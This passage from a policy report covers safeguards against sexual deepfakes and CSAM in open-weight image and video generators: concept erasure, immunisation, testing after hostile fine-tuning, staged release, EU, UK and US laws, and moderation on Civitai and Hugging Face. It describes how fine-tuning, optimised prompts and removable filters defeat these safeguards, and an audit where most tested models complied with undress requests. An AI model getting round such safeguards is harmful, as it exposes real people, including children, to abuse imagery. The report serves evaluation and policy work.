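| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 14% | 26% |

Before the dog pictures, Co-Erasing did as well as any method in the table, and a developer who tested it only then would have released the model with confidence. The percentages overstate nudity because the detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies as failures. This affects the individual percentages more than the comparison between before and after.

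Li, Xiong and colleagues propose a removal method called SHACE. They looked for attention heads that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes. Attention heads are small units that help connect the prompt to the picture. In erased models, the heads they looked for tended to drift back towards their original behaviour. SHACE leaves 30 of these heads unchanged and makes the removal elsewhere in the network.

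The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In a separate test that erased the concept of guns, freezing 30 heads chosen at random worked about as well on plain prompts as freezing the 30 most stable ones. The choice of heads mattered only against optimised prompts, which succeeded 16% of the time with the stable heads frozen and 42% with the random ones. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor similar methods can guarantee protection against a user who deliberately retrains the model on the erased concept.

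### Tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning it takes to restore an ability that the developer removed. Researchers who try to increase it often call their methods immunisation. Abdalla and colleagues' method, GIFT, attacks the concept in the inner layers as well as in the output. On pictures of the forbidden concept, it minimises:

immunisation loss = −(error in estimating the noise) + β × (distance between inner activations and random noise)

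Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at these pictures. The second term scrambles the information about them in the model's inner layers, and β sets the balance between the two terms. Between these steps, the method trains the model normally on harmless pictures so that it can still draw everything else.

Kamachee and colleagues cite Abdalla and colleagues' defence as resisting up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images. The evidence for that number is thin and comes from sample pictures generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. Abdalla and colleagues split 40 sexual images between building the defence and attacking it, but a real attacker would use different ones. The method also protected against only one concept at a time.

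In a more detailed test on artistic styles, GIFT blocked Van Gogh's style completely for about 600 steps. After that, the model began to reproduce the paintings in the attacker's training set, but it still couldn't paint a cat in the same style. This partial failure is less serious because an abuser gains nothing from a model that only copies pictures the abuser already has.

Defences usually withstand much less training when outsiders attack them than their developers report. Developers often report resistance to thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues put the best result under outside attack at several hundred steps. Most of that evidence comes from language models. Steps are also a poor unit, because one step can use one picture or a hundred and can change the weights a little or a lot. Time and money are easier to interpret. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands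 of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a model that did resist 2,500 steps might delay a determined user by an afternoon.

*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) is the most thorough test of immunisation for image models. It tested four methods, changing one part of the attack at a time so that it differed from the attack each method was designed to resist. Protection fell substantially. In many cases the immunised model relearned the forbidden ability nearly as well as an unprotected one, and sometimes at least as quickly.

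One of the four was IMMA, which had prevented relearning in Abdalla and colleagues' own comparison but badly damaged the model's other abilities. Its failure against unfamiliar attacks suggests that a defence's success in its inventors' tests is weak evidence of how it will do after release. GIFT, which was not among the four, may avoid this weakness because it doesn't simulate a particular attack during training, but that needs testing. The study tested whether image generators could relearn painters' styles, not nudity, so its results may apply less closely to intimate images.

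There is also little research on making image and video generators resist retraining. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes such resistance as less developed for image models than for text models, and IMMA was the only method available to compare with its own. Both 2026 studies of image generators used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. Version 1.4 has 860 million weights, compared with 5.6 billion in FLUX 3 Image Klein and 33 billion in MiniMax's video model H3. Kamachee and colleagues expect the same removal methods to work on video models, but most of the research they cite concerns still images. A developer that claims today that a large video model is tamper-resistant therefore needs to supply its own evidence.

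### Testing after hostile fine-tuning

Developers usually test a model by giving it forbidden prompts and counting how often it complies. This resembles what an abuser can do with a closed model, but an open-weight model can also be fine-tuned, and the Co-Erasing result shows how misleading a test that omits fine-tuning can be. A realistic test would fine-tune copies of the finished model in several hostile ways and measure how much work it took to restore the ability the safeguards were meant to remove.

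Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence of such tests in the technical reports of the ten popular open-weight video model families they studied.

| Subject, in relation to intimate imagery | Families covering it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 4, each in less than a paragraph |
| Safeguards added after training | 1 (NVIDIA's Cosmos) |
| Tests of the released model | 1 (CogVideoX), in less than a paragraph |
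| Tests after hostile fine-tuning | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| A mention in the licence | 5 |

More model families addressed intimate imagery in their licences than in any technical measure, although the licences are nearly unenforceable. The survey covered only documents in English and predates the 2026 models, including H3. A missing report also doesn't prove that a developer did nothing. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all the developers, but only CogVideoX's replied, saying briefly that they had done some filtering and testing.

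Cost is a weak excuse for skipping these tests, because if a hostile fine-tuning run costs tens of dollars, a company that could afford to train the model can afford dozens of runs. Yet Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with a published test of this kind.

A better excuse is that there is no agreed test for these safeguards. A defence that withstands one attack can fail against another, and researchers don't yet know which attacks a developer has to try, so a developer can choose ones that its model will survive.

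Testing for CSAM is harder still, because making the test images would usually be a crime. Researchers have two partial solutions. One is to test a harmless substitute, such as the pictures of children wearing glasses, which shows whether a model can combine two concepts but not how well it would combine the real ones. The other, which *Evaluation without Generation* explores, is to examine a model's weights for signs of what it specialises in, without producing any images. Fine-tuning leaves traces in the weights, so this could help identify models that people have already adapted for abuse, but it is less suited to predicting how easily someone could adapt a new one.

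### Staged release

Kamachee and colleagues describe how a developer can release a model in stages. The developer first offers the model through an API and watches what people ask for. It then lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers, which reveals what they would like to add. Next, it publishes some of the model's layers and runs the rest itself. Finally, it releases all the weights. At each stage before that, the developer can still fix a problem or stop.

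Microsoft's failed attempt to withdraw VibeVoice-TTS is a good argument for offering a model through an API before releasing its weights, since doing so might have revealed the misuse while the company could still respond. MiniMax released H3's weights three days after announcing the model, which left little time to learn from users.

The stage that divides a model's layers between the user's computer and the developer's server is the least practical for image generators, because the picture has to pass between the two at every denoising step. The fast version of Klein would need at least 16 exchanges for each image. Casper and colleagues also warn that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion of a model, and that nobody yet knows how large that portion must be to prevent this.

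Staged release also depends on abusers misusing the model during the early stages. Someone who plans to make illegal images and knows that the weights will follow in a few months has good reason to wait for a version that nobody monitors. The early stages are more likely to reveal careless misuse, or uses the developer hadn't thought of.

### Costs and the case for openness

These safeguards affect lawful users too. Filtering out nudity makes a model worse for life drawing, medical illustration and art history. It also excludes adults who make sexual images of themselves or of invented characters, a use that Kamachee and colleagues accept can be ethical. Abdalla and colleagues found that immunising Stable Diffusion with IMMA made it worse at unrelated subjects and harder to fine-tune for harmless ones. Harder fine-tuning would especially affect artists whose work depends on adapters. Abdalla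 and colleagues also warn that people could use methods like their own to censor legitimate creative work.

Small developers and universities have fewer resources for these safeguards. Staged release demands the most, because it means running servers and employing people to monitor how customers use the model. Filtering can require much less. Casper and colleagues cite a language-model project that filtered its data with less than 1% of the computation used in training, though the filter discarded many harmless documents. The greater risk for a small team is that it learns only at the end of training that the filter didn't work, and can't afford to train again.

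Supporters of open release argue that it lets people study and adapt models without a company's permission and prevents a few firms from controlling an important technology. Casper, a longtime safeguards researcher, says in his talk that these benefits are hard to overstate. Research on safeguards also depends on open release. Every experiment on concept removal described above needed access to a model's weights, and outsiders could not have discovered that immunisation fails if Stability AI had kept Stable Diffusion on its own servers.

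This is a strong argument against banning open weights but a weak one against asking developers to filter training data and test models before release, because a researcher or illustrator can do most of their work with a model that is bad at generating nudity. The conflict is sharper for immunisation because it tries to make the model hard to change, and the freedom to change it is much of the reason for publishing the weights. Given how poorly immunisation has performed, a developer with a limited budget would do better to spend it on data filtering and adversarial testing.

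### Checking a developer's safety claims

- **Location.** Find out whether the safeguard is in the weights or in a separate program. If it is separate, ignore it when judging home use.
- **Filtering.** Ask which classifier the developer used, where it set the cut-off, how much it removed and how much a manual check of the remainder found. A sentence like the one in Wan's report answers none of these.
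- **The attackers.** Look for tests by outsiders who chose their own data and methods. Give little weight to a defence that has faced only its inventors.
- **The measure.** Convert steps into hours and dollars, and compare the result with an unprotected copy of the same model. The difference between the two is what the safeguard adds.
- **Harmless changes.** Check whether the removed ability stays away after ordinary fine-tuning, such as teaching the model to draw a pet.
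- **The model and the task.** Make sure the tests used the model on offer, including its photo-editing functions, and measured intimate imagery. Results for Van Gogh's style on a model from 2022 are weak evidence about a video generator from 2026.
- **Misuse figures.** When a developer points to low misuse, divide by how much people use the model for anything else.
- **The decision.** Ask what test result would have stopped the release. If no result would have, the tests were not a safeguard.

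## Writing a law against tools made for sexual abuse imagery

Developers rarely publish tests of their models after hostile fine-tuning, and until recently they had little legal reason to run any. Laws on sexual imagery mostly punished the people who made or shared it, but since 2025 several legislatures have also banned software for making it. These bans were all hard to draft because an undressing app can use the same inpainting method as an ordinary photo editor.

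### Intent, design, function and missing safeguards

Laws in the UK and Texas restrict tools based on what their makers intended them to do. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to possess or supply anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. "Anything" includes information in electronic form, so a model adapter can qualify as well as a finished program. The Act also targets nudification tools. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

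The word "sole" helps defendants, because an operator who adds a swimwear try-on feature to an undressing app can claim a second purpose. The British wording makes that defense harder, although prosecutors still have to prove what the maker had in mind.

A 2025 Tennessee law makes it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce technology specifically designed to create AI-generated CSAM. A court can judge design partly from the tool itself, for instance if its interface offers no other use. But when the tool is a file of weights with no interface, the evidence of design is much the same as the evidence of intent. The law doesn't cover tools for making fake nude images of adults.

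Minnesota's law defines these tools by what they do. The owner of a website, app or program is liable for letting the public use it to make fake nude images of identifiable people, whatever the owner intended. This rule alone would cover ordinary photo editors, since a skilled retoucher can use one to paint a convincing nude body, so Minnesota exempts tools that demand real skill from the user. The exemption works for manual editing software but is less stable for generators, which no longer take much skill to run. A model could lose the exemption because somebody else built an easier program for running it.

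The European Union's ban covers tools made for sexual abuse imagery and also general-purpose generators whose providers did too little to prevent it. This makes it the broadest of the five laws and the only one that sets a standard for safeguards in a general image model.

### What the EU ban forbids

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two points to the AI Act's Article 5, which lists forbidden practices. Point (ba) concerns AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. Because it includes audio, it also applies to sexual recordings in a cloned voice.

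Point (bb) concerns systems that generate or alter CSAM, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from the international hotline network INHOPE, notes that generators can now produce such material without starting from a photograph of a child. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, treat wholly synthetic material as CSAM too.

A provider may not put a system on the EU market in either of two situations:

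- Making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification to reach, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The test for users is narrower. They break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Someone who gets a nude picture by accident does not break it, nor does someone who uses a badly protected generator to make landscapes.

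Under Recital 12, "reasonable and adequate" safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and results, and detecting abuse. The recital says the provider should also allow for foreseeable ways round the safeguards, except those that involve significant technical modification.

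The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital allows a sufficient reduction. Courts use recitals to interpret EU law but cannot let them override an article, so a developer who relies on the recital's weaker wording takes some risk.

This standard suits open-weight models poorly, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo a safeguard in the weights. A developer could therefore meet the "state of the art" requirement by using the best method available and still fail the requirement for a demonstrable reduction.

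Much then depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification", which Article 5 doesn't define. Switching off a filter surely doesn't count, while several days of fine-tuning on a large private collection probably does. Training an adapter for 15 minutes with an online tutorial, or downloading someone else's adapter, falls somewhere in between. A regulator could settle this by measuring the time, money and skill each change takes on a home computer. If it decided that the 15-minute training run was insignificant, few of today's open image models would comply.

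The recital allows for developers being unable to recall released weights. When people bypass the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recital specifically mentions open-source releases. A developer of open weights might only have to publish a better version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one.

The ban covers only credible depictions of a person, so cartoonish and physically impossible bodies fall outside it. It also excludes partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, and small edits to an existing nude, such as brightening it. Medical imaging and clothing try-on apps remain lawful if they expose nothing or have the person's consent. A service made for intimate pictures may operate, but the European Parliament and Council expect it to collect consent reliably and be able to prove it.

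For large companies, the AI Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the cap is whichever is lower. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary for a Swedish digital-rights site, gives only the rule for large companies. A nudification business with €4 million in annual sales would face a fine of at most €280,000, while a company the size of xAI's owner could face a far larger one for the same conduct.

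The Commission published draft guidelines on the two bans the day the bans took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The Commission could change its interpretation of the bans before the final version, and guidelines do not bind the courts.

### Weights, adapters and the two exemptions

The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from many of its rules, but not from the prohibitions in Article 5, so a developer cannot avoid those prohibitions by calling an undressing program open source.

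A better argument for developers of open weights is that a model alone is not a "system". Article 5 bans certain AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. For example, MiniMax supplied the H3 model, ComfyUI's developers supplied a program with no model in it, and the user combined the two at home. On a strict reading, nobody placed the complete system on the market.

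The wording of the new test supports the opposite reading. It requires regulators to look at a system's training, architecture and capabilities, which are mostly properties of the model. The recital's mention of open-source releases would also have little purpose if a developer could avoid the ban by leaving out the interface. A court would therefore have some grounds for applying the ban to a developer of open weights, especially if the developer also published sample code that runs the model with one command.

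Alexandersson's commentary says it isn't obvious that the ban covers distributing weights, but then says that uploading an adapter made for undressing people is illegal. The second statement may be right when someone offers a complete undressing tool, but the regulation's text does not clearly support it for an adapter alone.

A hobbyist who posts an adapter for fun can also argue that they have not placed it on the market under the AI Act. The Act defines this as supplying something in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, so it still covers a company that gives away a model to attract customers.

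Private use falls under the other exemption. The Act calls a person or organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer", unless the use is personal and non-professional. The new rule bans use only where "the deployer" has the forbidden purpose, so it probably doesn't apply to someone making pictures at home. Alexandersson nevertheless describes such home use as a direct breach of Article 5, but adds that national criminal law usually deals with it.

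The private-use exemption may not cover a person who assembles an undressing program at home. The exemption protects people as users, but under the Act a developer who supplies a system for its own use also puts that system into service. Prosecutors could therefore argue that the person has become the program's provider. A court may doubt that legislators meant a product-safety law to work that way when national law already punishes the images.

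### Enforcement in the first days

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. It was too early to judge the ban, since a regulator can hardly close a site within hours, but most operators had not withdrawn even though they had known the date since July.

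The sites seem to respond to the law mainly by asking users to confirm, in a box or pop-up, that they have consent. Mantzarlis uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Because the person in the picture didn't exist, the test harmed no one, but it also doesn't quite prove a breach, since the ban protects identifiable people. A site could say that it would have refused a real photograph. That is hard to believe if its only check is a tick-box, and a regulator with access to its software could test the claim.

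The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Grok on X fits both descriptions. National authorities supervise most other systems. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. A national authority would usually supervise an independent site of that kind, even though its operator may be anonymous and abroad.

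Some of those authorities have barely started work. The AI Act gave member states until August 2025 to appoint them, but Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, took on the role only in the summer of 2026, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). It received just over 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act, which covers far more than nudification. The regulation gives the late creation of national authorities as one reason for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but it did not postpone the nudification ban for that reason.

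The European Commission says that people and organisations can file complaints or enforce the bans directly in court. It has also used another law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep nudification apps off their services. Going through these platforms is probably the fastest way to get results, because an anonymous operator can ignore a fine but loses customers if they can't find or install its app.

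### Four cases under five laws

The table applies each law to four situations. The answers are readings of the wording, and courts could disagree with the less certain ones.

| Does the law reach it? | UK | Texas | Tennessee | Minnesota | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An app for undressing photographs of adults | Yes | Yes, if the state can prove it has no other purpose | No | Yes | Yes, unless it reliably collects consent |
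| A general image editor released with a removable filter | No | No | No | Possibly, if it takes little skill to undress someone | Probably, if it counts as a complete system |
| An adapter of a named adult | Only with proof that the maker meant it for intimate images | Unlikely | No | Unlikely | Unclear |
| A private user who combines harmless parts | Possibly, if the purpose is CSAM | Unlikely | Possibly, if the result is designed for CSAM | No | Probably not |

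The undressing app is the easy case, and the differences between the laws matter mainly when an operator tries to disguise it. An operator who rebrands the app as a fashion tool has a plausible defence in Texas but almost none in Minnesota, where the state only has to show what the app does. Under the EU ban, rebranding might get the app past the "intended purpose" test, which depends largely on the provider's own descriptions, but the second test would still apply.

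EU law differs from British, Texan and Minnesotan law in how it treats general-purpose image editors. Suppose a company publishes an editor whose only safeguard against undressing people is a separate filter that checks its output. British and Texan prosecutors would have no case, because the company built the editor for ordinary work. In Minnesota, the outcome could depend on whether a court considers the skill needed to run the editor or to remove its filter. An EU regulator could point out that disabling the filter is foreseeable and takes little technical work. The company would then need a safeguard in the model's weights, for example by filtering the training data.

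An adapter that reproduces a named adult's likeness is hard to bring under any of these laws because it usually has lawful uses, and any sexual element may come from the base model or another adapter. The adapter's description, sample pictures or training images could provide evidence of its purpose. Without such evidence, it is also hard to reach under Minnesota's approach, because the file alone does not undress anyone. The case would be far stronger in the UK and Tennessee if the named person were a child and the training pictures were abuse images.

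Laws on tools are hard to apply to private users. Someone might download a general model, an adapter that reproduces an acquaintance's face and another that improves the drawing of nude bodies. Each developer can truthfully say that their part has lawful uses. The forbidden tool exists only while the parts are combined on that person's computer, perhaps for a few minutes. If the purpose is to make CSAM, the British offence of possessing something adapted for making it may apply. For images of adults, a prosecutor will usually do better to rely on an offence of making or sharing the image.

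### Proving what a model is for

In November 2026, Mai and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, described three problems of proof. Investigators have to show intent from a seized model and establish what it was trained on. They may also have to persuade a court that the model's weights count as an image.

A file of weights doesn't record why the model was made. Investigators can test what the model produces, but a general model can also produce abusive images, so ability alone doesn't show that anyone made or adapted it for abuse. Testing it this way would also mean creating illegal material. Better evidence is usually elsewhere on the computer, in saved prompts, training folders, file names and messages about the model. There is much less evidence when a suspect downloaded a model and kept nothing else, particularly if a stranger made it. Signs of specialisation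 in the weights could at least give police grounds for a closer search.

Identifying the training data is a separate problem because training changes the weights without leaving a list of the pictures used. Some adapters carry notes about their training, but anyone can edit or delete them. A model tends to estimate the noise added to a picture slightly more accurately if it was trained on that picture. An investigator with a suspected picture can therefore run a statistical test that compares the model's error on it with the error on similar pictures that can't have been in the training data. The gap is often too small to prove anything about a large base model, which was trained on most of its pictures only a few times. An adapter may have been trained on each of its 20 pictures hundreds of times, which should make the gap easier to detect.

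The test works only if investigators already have the training images. They can't infer from a model's output that it was trained on CSAM, because a model may be able to produce CSAM without any in its training data.

The last difficulty comes from an older law, the UK's Protection of Children Act 1978. As amended, it counts electronic data that can be converted into an indecent photograph as an indecent photograph. Parliament meant this to cover ordinary image files. Like a model file, a compressed picture is a string of numbers, and nobody doubts that possessing the compressed file means possessing the picture.

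Weights differ because they don't convert into any particular picture. The output also depends on the user's prompt and some random noise, so the same file can produce a picture of a bowl of fruit or an illegal image. If the ability to produce an illegal image were enough, everyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion might count as possessing indecent images of children, and courts are unlikely to accept that. A narrower rule would treat weights as an indecent image only if they contain a memorised illegal picture that someone can recover.

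Simple arithmetic suggests where memorisation is possible. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 860 million weights, and its developers trained it mainly on the English part of LAION-5B, about two billion captioned pictures. At 16 bits per weight:

860 million × 16 ÷ 2 billion ≈ 7 bits per picture

That is less than a computer normally uses to store one letter. The model can have memorised some pictures, especially ones that appeared many times, but it can't hold copies of them all. By contrast, if the maker of the 52 MB adapter described earlier trained it on 20 pictures, it has 2.6 MB for each, enough to hold a good-quality photograph. The adapter didn't necessarily store the pictures, but the argument that there isn't enough room fails for adapters.

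Courts have disagreed about a similar question in copyright law, which is whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a High Court judge in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model didn't store them. The same month a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics that they could reproduce. Neither ruling settles the criminal question, but together they suggest that what a model can reproduce will matter more than its training data.

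The British ban on tools avoids much of the argument over whether an adapter is an image, because prosecutors can instead show that somebody made it for creating CSAM. They have to prove that purpose, so the evidence around the file is very important.

### Testing without breaking the law

Testing whether a model will produce CSAM can itself create illegal images, so the UK's Crime and Policing Act provides a defence for authorised testing. Ministers can approve developers and child-protection organisations to run these tests under conditions. Limiting the defence to approved testers is sensible because an offender could easily claim to be doing research, but it also means that independent researchers and small open-source projects need approval before testing.

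The United States has no federal equivalent. Texas protects a developer that discovers a breach of the state's AI law through adversarial testing, but only from liability under that law. The protection doesn't permit anyone to make CSAM, so American developers depend on harmless substitutes when they test. Perversely, a company can avoid the legal risk of testing by releasing a model without checking whether it can produce CSAM.

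The EU's ban on CSAM tools makes an exception for people who had a right to act under national law, and the European Parliament and Council count legitimate adversarial testing as such a case. Because the exception depends on national law, whether a laboratory can rely on it may differ between member states.

Testing for intimate images of adults is easier, because adults can consent. Mantzarlis proposes a legal safe harbour for testers who use real photographs donated for the purpose. This would fix the weakness of testing sites with invented people, but the law would need careful drafting, because a donor who agrees to the test has consented to the resulting nude image, and the site could argue that it did nothing forbidden. A regulator should be able to treat the result as evidence if the site never checked whether the donor had agreed.

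### Overbreadth and open source

In April 2026, before the EU ban passed, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch welcomed it but wanted careful drafting to spare legitimate uses (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026, *Addition to the AI Act*). Köver reports that the group's concern about open source was that making developers liable for every conceivable misuse by other people would hold back research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

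Köver replies that the final rules account for this by making anyone who deliberately alters an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, responsible for the altered system. That is fair to a developer whose safeguards take real effort to remove. It offers less protection to one who releases a model with a detachable filter, because it is predictable that others will remove it. Sexual deepfakes are also among the best-known misuses of image generators, so a developer can hardly call them unforeseeable. The open-source objection remains strong for small projects, which may not be able to afford the filtering and testing that regulators come to expect. Guidelines that set an affordable minimum would help these projects more than an exemption would.

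Alexandersson objects that a tool can't know whether the person in a photograph has consented, and that providers will block too much lawful material to avoid enormous fines. Both points are persuasive. A general editor can't practically check consent, so its provider will probably block requests to undress anyone who looks real. Artists and consenting adults will then lose a lawful use of mainstream tools, despite the exclusions in the recitals. The loss is fairly small, since adults can still take intimate photographs of themselves and a specialised service can verify consent. A provider that blocks all nudity, including drawings and medical illustrations, would go well beyond what the ban requires.

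The same commentary warns that people will move to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad. Some certainly will, but a teenager who wants a picture of a classmate may give up when the app disappears.

In the United States, narrow wording also has a constitutional advantage. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down parts of a federal ban on child pornography made without real children, because the ban covered too much protected speech. A state that bans general-purpose image software could face a similar challenge. The Texas and Tennessee laws are less vulnerable to one, but they leave out the general models on which many abusive tools depend.

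## Making model-hosting sites screen and remove models

Legislators who struggle to define an abusive model can instead regulate the sites where people find such models. A model-hosting site gives each upload its own page and lets strangers find it through search. An adapter that generates images of a particular actress would work just as well if downloaded from a private server, but few people would come across it there.

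A handful of sites do most of this distribution. Hugging Face held more than 2.9 million models of all kinds in July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). Civitai, which specialises in image and video generators, reported that users trained 446,000 adapters on the site in 2024 (cited by Kamachee and colleagues). Biometric Update describes a study of requests that Civitai users posted for others to fulfil, in which 86% of the requests for deepfakes involved adapters, which means many requesters wanted the means to make pictures and not just a single picture.

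### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

Civitai changed its rules because it needed a company to process its card payments. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that in spring 2025 the site banned several kinds of sexual content and stopped people from earning money on models of real people. It still lost its card processor, and according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, card payments were to stop on 23 May, which would also stop new memberships and sales of the site's currency for generating images.

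The day before that deadline, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people. The post calls this a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. It also cites the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images signed that week. The ban is blunt because it covers innocent depictions as well as sexualized ones, but it saves moderators from having to guess what a model is for.

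Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, reported in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. (Hawkins and colleagues had counted almost 35,000 at the end of 2024, using a narrower definition.) Users began organising to save the models before Civitai banned them, and by July 2025 they had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. The copies had generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name didn't find them, and people used a separate index instead.

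404 Media traced the copies using the Zurich researchers' list of deleted models, which included each file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash even if their names differ. With such a list, Hugging Face could have compared hashes automatically and blocked exact copies at upload. This method fails if someone alters the file even slightly, but it costs almost nothing.

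Hugging Face relied on complaints to find models that make deepfake porn. When asked about the models, a spokesperson told people to report any they knew of, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The company then removed some of the models the journalists had sent links to, but left others up and did not ban the main uploaders. A few accounts had posted much of the material, so closing them would have been an easy first step.

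The problem remained in June 2026, when Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was offering more than a dozen adapters intended for making fake nude images of prominent people in and around politics. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content that involves minors or is made without explicit consent, but in 2025 the news site 404 Media found no express ban on models of real people. An adapter clearly breaks the rules if its filename names both a senator and a pornographic base model, but one called "Test model" is much harder to judge.

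Civitai has since built a larger moderation system. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), the company's own account, describes software that scans prompts and model descriptions, classifies pictures and looks for celebrities, with users adding millions of ratings a month. In October 2025 Civitai began accepting card payments again, through Stripe, on a version of the site without sexual content. It also says it is working on ways to verify consent, which might let some models of real people return.

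Those checks focus on words and pictures. *Evaluation without Generation* notes that Civitai still relies on users and outsiders to report harmful models. A model's name is poor evidence of whether it is harmful. In January 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for ordinary words that people often use as code for abusive material and got more than 26,000 results. Many of those models may be harmless, and the search would have missed harmful models with generic names.

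### The 2026 audit of apps on Hugging Face

Besides storing files, Hugging Face runs apps, called Spaces, that users write and visitors open in a browser, often for free. Because these apps run on servers, Hugging Face could screen the photographs visitors upload and the results they get, which it can't do when people download a model and run it themselves.

For an audit of these apps published in July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics collected the most-liked apps in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the finished picture, usually with the filter supplied with Stable Diffusion. None checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph. The sample was nearly 500 apps, according to a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so only about 15 had any check.

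Even if an app's code contains no filter, the model's weights or an outside service might block a request, so Bouchaud and Semenzin also tested the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing apps. They gave each model the same AI-generated picture of a woman and one plain request to undress her, and seven complied. The test was small, but the researchers did not try to get around any safeguards, so a determined user would probably succeed at least as often.

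To find out what visitors ask for, the researchers published their own image-editing apps, which recorded each request and returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual in nature | 73% of all requests | 789 |
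| Seeking to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph | 83% of the sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of the sexual requests | 53 |

Women were the targets in 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of requests, which supports other evidence that most targets are not famous. Some of the photographs may themselves have been AI-generated.

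To protect privacy, Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded no accounts or addresses, so the 789 sexual requests could have come from hundreds of people or from a few dozen who kept rewording theirs after each error. The share across all image-editing apps may be lower than 73%, because an unfamiliar new app may attract people whom better-known editors have already refused. This casts doubt on their argument that 73% is a lower bound because they did not advertise the apps for sexual use. Even so, 53 requests involving minors in one week, to apps that never produced a picture, are strong evidence that Hugging Face needs some control here.

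Hugging Face did not respond to detailed questions from *WIRED*, though some pages promoting nudification services disappeared after the magazine contacted it. On 30 July Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to ask the company how it reviewed apps, how many it had removed, and how a victim could report one. She requested answers by 20 August, but her letter cannot compel a reply. The letter cites *WIRED* for the company's position that some developers had left a "gap" in their safeguards, which it was working to address, and that filtering prompts or results across the whole site was not technically possible.

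Paul Bouchaud, who led the audit, told WIRED that such filtering would be easy. AI Forensics recommends central filters for both requests and results, according to Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026). Hugging Face has a point that a universal filter would be difficult, because the site has 1.5 million Spaces, each author writes their own code, and an app can handle pictures in almost any format or send them to a server elsewhere.

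Hugging Face could screen image apps without inspecting every exchange. It could require them to include a standard check before listing them, or test each app with an artificial photograph. In *Unmoderated by Design* (August 2026), AI Forensics announced a prototype that runs such a test automatically and had already found apps on the site that could produce intimate images. Hugging Face could then require those apps to add a filter without deleting the underlying models. Most of the models in the audit are general image editors with many lawful uses.

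### Screening an adapter without making a picture

American hosts can't lawfully test an adapter for CSAM by generating pictures. *Evaluation without Generation*, by researchers at MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, proposes Gaussian probing. This method looks inside the model for signs that someone trained the adapter on abuse images.

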